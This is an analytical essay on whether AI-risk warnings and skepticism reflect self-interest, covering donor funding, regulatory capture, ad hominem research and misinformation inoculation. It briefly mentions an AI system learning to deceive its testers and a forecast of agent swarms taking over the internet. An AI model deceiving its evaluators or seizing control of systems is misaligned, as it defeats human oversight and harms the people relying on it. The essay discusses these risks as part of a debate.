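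Yandle's theory explains why some rules pass, not whether the harm they target is real. In 1977, for example, the US Congress effectively required new coal power stations to install equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, and mining interests in the eastern states wanted to keep selling their high-sulphur coal. Sulphur pollution was harmful, but the mining interests' influence made the rule more expensive than necessary.

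Tobacco is another example, and an answer to Trump's question about industries that ask for regulation. Philip Morris and many public health groups supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes. Some competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it hard to win customers from the most popular brand, but Philip Morris's support for the law did not make cigarettes any safer.

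For AI, the theory suggests looking for self-interest in the details of a rule: who pays for the evaluators, which companies are exempt, and whether newcomers have to meet standards that the leaders wrote. The theory also applies to opponents of regulation. Researchers who sincerely value open models have argued against the same bills as investors who own shares in AI companies. One person can also have both motives. Amodei may believe everything he writes about the danger and still prefer regulation that suits his company.

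### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture investor who advises Trump on AI, makes an accusation much closer to the original merchants-of-doubt charge. He says a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors has paid to turn Americans against AI. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the warnings of September 2026 were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the coming elections and to competition from open models.

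Sacks relies on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology. According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), she has listed hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism. The donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype; Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who is now in prison for fraud. Weiss-Blatt puts the total at over $1 billion and calls the movement "top down".

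Much of this funding is well documented. By Weiss-Blatt's account, the largest donor by far is Open Philanthropy, which distributes Moskovitz's money and is now called Coefficient Giving. In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that the institute valued at about $665 million. The donors also have ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, and stated on the grant's public page that Open Philanthropy's director was engaged to Amodei's sister. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic, as did Bankman-Fried's companies.

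An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the organization believes technology has greatly improved people's lives, that AI has enormous potential but also poses "unprecedented risks", and that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing them. This doesn't really answer Weiss-Blatt's point that the money is concentrated. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a better reply by saying that rich people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He also thinks the groups are more fragmented than Sacks suggests.

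Sacks's main evidence that the money worked is a survey in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm. But when the polling company Ipsos asked the same question at the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, the figures were 78 and 35 per cent. The gap was almost as large before most Americans had heard anyone predict extinction, and American opinion then became slightly more favourable. Adelstein notes that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the issues these donors are known for funding work on.

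A few donors have paid for many of the people who study and publicise catastrophic risk, which makes the concern look more widespread than it otherwise would. Researchers whose jobs depend on the danger have a conflict of interest, as Andreessen said, and a listener should discount their testimony as they would a company employee's. If ten groups depend on the same donor, their agreement shouldn't count as ten independent opinions. The stronger charge, that these researchers are mouthpieces for their donors, is as hard to support as it is against skeptics, because most of the donors held their views before they gave the money and many of the researchers held theirs before they received it.

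Coxon's resignation is an example. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026), who also develops advanced AI, argues that Coxon belonged to the effective altruist movement before he worked on language models. Goertzel says Coxon reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022, but calls the exact figure "online gossip". He thinks Coxon is sincere and chose his moment for the greatest effect.

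A scholarship of that size, four years earlier, is a poor explanation for giving up shares probably worth far more. But Goertzel makes a good point about the order of events. If Coxon already feared AI when he joined OpenAI, his alarm is weaker evidence about what he saw there than if he had arrived unconcerned. By most accounts, he had also spent only a few weeks or months at Anthropic. Hubinger's agreement supports part of what Coxon said, though Hubinger had also worried about AI for years.

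*Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reproduces a post from the publication Pirate Wires that makes another allegation about Coxon. The post cites unnamed sources who say that a public relations firm booked his interviews, although he had said he was not working with outside organisations. If the sources are right, he misled people about who was helping him, though hiring a publicist is itself ordinary for somebody with millions of new readers.

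### Are the replies any good?

Alexander, a psychiatrist who has written about AI risk for many years, calls the stories of a corporate plot "clearly false". He argues that experts without ties to AI companies are just as worried, that company leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Lovely made similar points two years earlier.

The first reason is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear. Hinton left Google before he began campaigning, Bengio has worked mainly in universities, and many of the surveyed researchers who gave AI a substantial chance of causing extinction are academics. Some of Alexander's examples are less independent than they look. Hinton had worked at Google for ten years. Alexander presents Paul Christiano as someone who left OpenAI for a non-profit, but Axios reports that Christiano had joined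 OpenAI's board a month before Alexander's essay appeared.

Alexander also overstates the case when he says that outsiders are "just as concerned", since comparisons between academics and company researchers have conflicting results. And even if independent experts support the warnings, companies may still be amplifying them, because a company that wanted to spread fear could publicise Hinton's views.

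The second reason is that dated records show a salary can't have created Amodei's and Altman's opinions about AI risk. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before he worked in AI, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about it at length. In a July 2017 podcast, Amodei said he hoped that organisations building AI would cooperate on safety, which is roughly what he proposed in 2026. Altman published his warning about superhuman machines in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI began.

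Part of the case for founding OpenAI was that somebody more careful than Google should build advanced AI first, so fear of the technology helped the company raise its original money. People can also believe something for years and start to emphasise it when doing so benefits them. The early statements are strong evidence of sincerity in 2013 or 2015, but somewhat weaker evidence about the motives for a press campaign in 2026. Lovely similarly trusts what the founders said a decade ago more than what they say now.

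The third reason is the weakest. Lovely argues that if frightening people helped technology companies, more of their leaders would do it, but most play the danger down. This refutes the idea that the whole industry gains from fear. But Nvidia sells chips to everyone and would lose from a slowdown, while a company that is ahead in the race might gain from one, so self-interest would lead their leaders to say different things. Philip Morris's support for the 2009 law also shows that asking for regulation can be a clever strategy. And even if warning people were a foolish strategy, a company might still try it.

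Kokotajlo and Coxon risked large sums by leaving and speaking out, which is better evidence of sincerity than any of these arguments, because people don't usually risk money to repeat a claim they don't believe. That doesn't show their warnings are accurate, though, and skeptics can point to LeCun's willingness to annoy Meta as evidence that he is sincere too.

### The five marks on both sides

The five marks were designed to detect manufactured doubt. Using them to detect manufactured alarm requires reversing the first two. There would have to be strong evidence that the danger is small, and the people raising the alarm would have to know about that evidence.

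| Mark | Industry-backed doubt | Warnings from companies and donor-funded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Strong existing evidence against the message | Only against narrow claims, such as that the "black box" problem was solved | None that rules out a catastrophe, though nobody can justify a precise probability |
| Private knowledge of it | No document found | No document found; early private statements match public ones |
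| An organised campaign | Leading the Future and its allies | Public First, and many groups that share a few donors |
| Concealed funding | Influencers paid through Build American AI | Most of Public First Action's donors |
| A message that does not change with the evidence | Huang's "0% chance"; Leading the Future softened slightly in 2026 | Amodei dropped his objection to slowing down; Altman's tone has changed several times |

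The similarities in the middle of the table are a reason to ask both sides for donor lists, but only the first two marks could show that either side is lying. The Huang entry also deserves some caution, because people often say "zero" when they mean "not worth worrying about".

A change of message can be a good or bad sign. Amodei attributes his to the break-ins and to how fast AI now improves AI, reasons outsiders can partly check. Altman's shifts are harder to connect to any particular finding.

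Warnings are also difficult to test against events. If people are still here in 2036, that will favour the skeptics only slightly, because Hubinger's estimate implies a chance of survival of up to 90 per cent and a skeptic's implies nearly 100. Amodei's botnet forecast is more useful because it has a date. He said a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, or by September 2027. If AI agents are nowhere near able to do that by then, he should say so and lower his estimate of the danger, just as LeCun should have reconsidered after the attack on Hugging Face.

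## What the comparison does to an audience

Comparing a skeptic to the tobacco industry's scientists also affects people who hear the comparison. Experiments in other fields suggest that an accusation about money can change what people believe even when the accuser says nothing about the evidence.

### Attacking the scientist or the data

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), the psychologists Barnes, Johnston and colleagues measured how much different kinds of attack lower people's belief in a scientific claim. They tested 439 US college students and then 199 adults from across the country. Everyone read 12 short test claims, mixed with 12 others that disguised the study's purpose. Six of the test claims stood alone, and each of the other six came with a different kind of attack. The test claims were invented or obscure, so that nobody would already have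 a firm opinion. In one, a Dr Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers.

Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale. Barnes and colleagues compared these ratings with the average rating from people who saw the same claim without an attack.

| What participants learned about Dr Martinez | Effect on students | Effect on adults |
|---|---|---|
| His study had no control group | 0.44 | 0.39 |
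| He fabricated data in this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| He fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| The powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| His degree came from a university with very low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Many colleagues thought he was sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The figures are effect sizes, which divide the average drop in rating by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings varied. Students who read about a conflict of interest lowered their rating by 0.59 points, and the standard deviation was 1.41, which gives an effect of about 0.4, usually considered moderate in psychology. The first four attacks did not differ reliably from one another, and the last two had no reliable effect.

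Barnes and colleagues found that pointing to a consulting fee damaged a claim's credibility about as much as alleging fraud, though they had expected attacks on the data to do the most damage. Treating the two alike is hard to justify, because a conflict of interest weakens a study's evidence without eliminating it, as made-up data would.

An accusation of fraud in the study itself, which discredits both the scientist and the data, also did no more harm than pointing out the missing control group. Barnes and colleagues suggest that one damaging attack leaves little trust to lose. They did not test a flaw and a conflict of interest together, but the result suggests that a critic with a good objection to a skeptic's argument may gain little by also mentioning the skeptic's shares.

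These were reactions to strangers and unfamiliar subjects, recorded within moments. Dr Martinez never got to reply. People who have followed Yann LeCun or Geoffrey Hinton for years would probably change their minds less. The tactic also works for people who are wrong. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91 per cent of anti-vaccine websites claim that conflicts of interest are rife in medicine.

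### Warning people about fake experts

Psychologists have also used the tobacco story to protect people from misinformation, through a method called inoculation. It involves warning people about a misleading technique and explaining what is wrong with it before they encounter it. The method is named after vaccination because people first see the bad argument in a weakened form.

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports two experiments that tried this on climate change. In the first, most of the 714 American participants read a made-up news article that gave climate scientists and contrarians equal space. Some had first read how tobacco companies staged a fake debate to confuse the public. Others had first read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. Everyone then estimated how many climate scientists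 agree.

| What participants read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| The article only | 63.5% |
| The tobacco warning, then the article | 70.0% |
| The 97 per cent figure, then the article | 86.1% |
| The figure and the warning, then the article | 83.9% |

The tobacco warning undid the damage from the article, but people's estimates were still 27 points below the true figure. Telling them the figure worked much better, and adding the warning didn't improve the result. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of giving the figure, since participants were estimating a number they had just read. A meta-analysis cited in *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* found that inoculation generally builds more resistance to later attacks than messages that only support the correct view.

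The warning also slightly reduced trust in contrarian scientists without reducing trust in climate scientists. So a story about dishonest experts doesn't have to make people suspicious of all experts.

The second experiment used a real piece of misinformation, the Oregon Petition, which denies that greenhouse gases are disrupting the climate. More than 31,000 people with science degrees have signed it, but only a bachelor's degree is required, and over 99 per cent of the signatories have no expertise in climate science. Half of the 392 participants first read a warning about "fake experts" that did not mention the petition. It was illustrated with an old cigarette advertisement in which 20,679 physicians said that Lucky Strikes were "less irritating".

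Without the warning, the petition lowered the average estimate of scientific agreement from 54.5 to 44.5 per cent. People who read the warning first estimated 51.6 per cent. These differences between averages were not statistically significant. The clearer result was that the petition made strong supporters of free markets less likely to accept climate science, and the warning prevented this. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so that finding needs support from other studies.

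In a related experiment described in *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, inoculation still gave full protection against climate misinformation when a week passed between the warning and the misinformation. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* also calls the effects of inoculation relatively stable, though it mentions recent studies that raise doubts about the protection.

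Inoculation seems to work better when people have an authority they trust. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022) gave people false information and then corrected it. Inoculated participants relied on the false information less when the correction came from a highly credible source, but the source's credibility made no difference for participants who had not been inoculated.

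### When experts disagree

Climate scientists agree about the cause of warming, so a person who becomes suspicious of the few who dissent ends up closer to the majority view. AI researchers have no such agreement about catastrophe. If a warning about fake experts leads people to ignore everyone who doubts a danger, they will think all experts accept it. That is a small mistake if 97 out of 100 experts accept the danger, but if only 60 do, people will miss a real disagreement.

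The suspicion may also spread to both sides. Cook and colleagues told participants that one side had copied the tobacco companies, and nobody in the experiment accused the other side of doing so. People who follow the AI debate hear the accusation from all sides. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes Marc Andreessen dismissing some of the people who warn about AI as "self-interested opportunists". It also cites Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who trace optimism about AI to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism. The paper points to research showing that most people poorly understand how AI works and rely heavily on what prominent figures say about it. If those figures mostly say that their opponents are dishonest, a listener could sensibly decide to trust none of them.

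Even surveys of experts, which could help the public here, attract the same suspicion. Scientific American reported that some researchers thought money from the effective altruism movement might have influenced how AI Impacts worded its questions about extinction. That concern was reasonable to raise, but anyone can read the questions and judge the wording directly.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that Americans already view AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research has unintended consequences. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one in five US adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Those whom others trusted included researchers at universities and non-profits, who have the most to lose if accusations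 about donors catch on. Neither survey shows that accusations caused the distrust.

The Annenberg researchers also found that views of AI scientists divide less along party lines than views of climate scientists. Calling AI skeptics "deniers" could widen that divide, because it links AI to climate change, on which Americans already disagree by party.

### Baum's advice on superintelligence

Seth Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), the companion to his paper on politicized skepticism, considers how to correct false beliefs when experts disagree. Baum counts any false claim as misinformation, even if nobody knows yet that it is false. Some false claims are easy to identify. Steven Pinker had written that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence, when dozens of projects existed, including one at his own university.

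Other cases can't be settled yet. Nick Bostrom worries that a dangerous AI system could learn to deceive its testers before they notice anything wrong. Ben Goertzel expects that an immature system would reveal the problem before it learned to deceive them. One of them must be wrong about any particular system, but nobody can inoculate the public against the mistaken view without knowing which one it is.

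Baum thinks preventing misinformation is usually easier than correcting it, and suggests deterring people from spreading it by putting their reputations at risk. He cites an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who wrote to a random selection of US state legislators about the harm they could suffer if fact-checkers caught them making false statements. Those legislators were then less likely to make such statements. For AI, Baum suggests spreading a message such as "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI", a play on the title of Pinker's book.

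The letters only weakly support that slogan. They warned legislators about false statements, which a fact-checker can identify, while the slogan criticises a person. Baum recognises that such criticism could backfire. It may make people building AI less willing to listen to safety advice, make the critic look negative or hostile to free speech, or please a professional contrarian.

Baum's suggestion for inoculation has a similar weakness. He would tell people that projects to build general AI exist, which anyone can check, and perhaps also explain why some people deny it. His example of such an explanation is Torres's theory that Pinker dismisses superintelligence to protect a story in which science brings progress. But Baum wrote in his other paper that year that nobody had documented Pinker's motives, so the audience would be learning a guess.

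Baum also proposes building a consensus based on the best available analysis before publicising it. In the meantime, he recommends acknowledging what people value before challenging what they believe, which comparing them to tobacco scientists does not do. Someone could tell AI researchers that their work is important before explaining why superintelligence may be possible. With people who fear catastrophe, Baum would agree that extreme risks matter before explaining why superintelligence may not be such a large one.

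### What nobody has tested about AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI expert's funding or employer makes people believe the expert less, and the closest studies varied other factors.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from -100 to 100, bad news lowered people's opinion of that effect by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. Who delivered the news made little difference, though neither speaker had an obvious stake in AI.

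Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment that came closer. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults read a social media post about an AI risk that came from one of six sources, including scientists and AI companies. The published description gives the design but no results. The design would also not separate the effect of expertise from that of financial interest, because scientists and companies differ in both.

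*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that warning Americans that a chatbot might be politically biased made it less persuasive about economic policy. That fits the findings of Barnes and colleagues, but people may react differently to a warning about a human expert.

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned dials to show their reactions to scripts about AI. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced the three men with an account of the attack on Hugging Face and was much more persuasive. Engagious also changed other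 parts of the script and did not assign people to the versions at random, so the test can't show how much the speakers mattered. Still, it suggests that evidence can persuade people when famous names do not. Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed safety measures, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

A proper test would be fairly simple. Each participant would read one of two short arguments by the same fictional computer scientist, either that AI is unlikely to escape human control or that it might. Each would also be told that the scientist either had no financial ties, worked for a frontier company, owned shares in one, or relied on grants from a donor who fears extinction, making eight groups in all. Some participants could read the tobacco comparison first. Everyone would then rate the argument, the scientist and AI experts in general. The last rating would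 show whether suspicion of the scientist had spread to other experts.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, a study needs a certain number of people in each group, which is about 16 divided by the square of the effect size. For an effect of 0.4, like the one Barnes and colleagues found in students, that is 100 people per group. If the effect for AI is half as large, the study needs 400 per group, or 3,200 people across eight groups, before adding the tobacco comparison. A commercial survey company could recruit that many in a few days.

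### Ties, techniques and insults

Until someone runs such a test, advocates can only extrapolate from other subjects. Naming a financial tie gives listeners information they need, but it is less neutral than it looks. The sentence about Dr Martinez's consulting did as much damage as an accusation of fraud, although it didn't accuse him of anything. A journalist who mentions the ties of skeptics but not those of people who warn about AI therefore favours one side, even if every sentence is accurate.

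People can also discount a speaker's claims too little. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites work by Cain and colleagues showing that disclosing a conflict of interest sometimes increases trust. Perhaps a speaker who volunteers the information seems honest, whereas the participants in the foot powder study learned it from somebody else. In either case, it helps to state the size of the tie and the speaker's argument, so that listeners can judge more than the fact that a tie exists.

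An advocate can warn people about a technique without guessing at a skeptic's motives. The advocate can explain that companies have sometimes demanded certainty to delay regulation, and suggest asking anyone who wants more evidence what would be enough. Cook and colleagues' second experiment gives some reason to think such a warning can work without naming a target. The warning is safest against narrow claims on which the evidence is clear, such as the claim that researchers have solved the "black box" problem. If used against doubt about catastrophe in general, it could teach people to distrust anyone who asks a fair question.

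Calling someone a shill, or secretly paid promoter, is the riskiest choice. It asserts dishonesty, which requires evidence about that person, and it gives them an easy reply. In 2003 the *British Medical Journal* published a study, partly funded by tobacco money, that found little harm from secondhand smoke. Critics had serious objections to its methods, but Barnes and colleagues note that many of the responses were personal, with words such as "comic" and "crappy". The insults made it easier for James Enstrom, who co-wrote the study, to present himself as a victim. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, he answered that his critics were trying to suppress findings that didn't suit their politics, and he compared their tactics to those of Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist whose opponents lost their jobs and in some cases their lives.

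Such accusations may also put off the audience. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* describes short videos that teach people to recognise five manipulation techniques, including attacking the person instead of the argument. Someone who has learned to spot this could hear the word "shill" and become more suspicious of the accuser.
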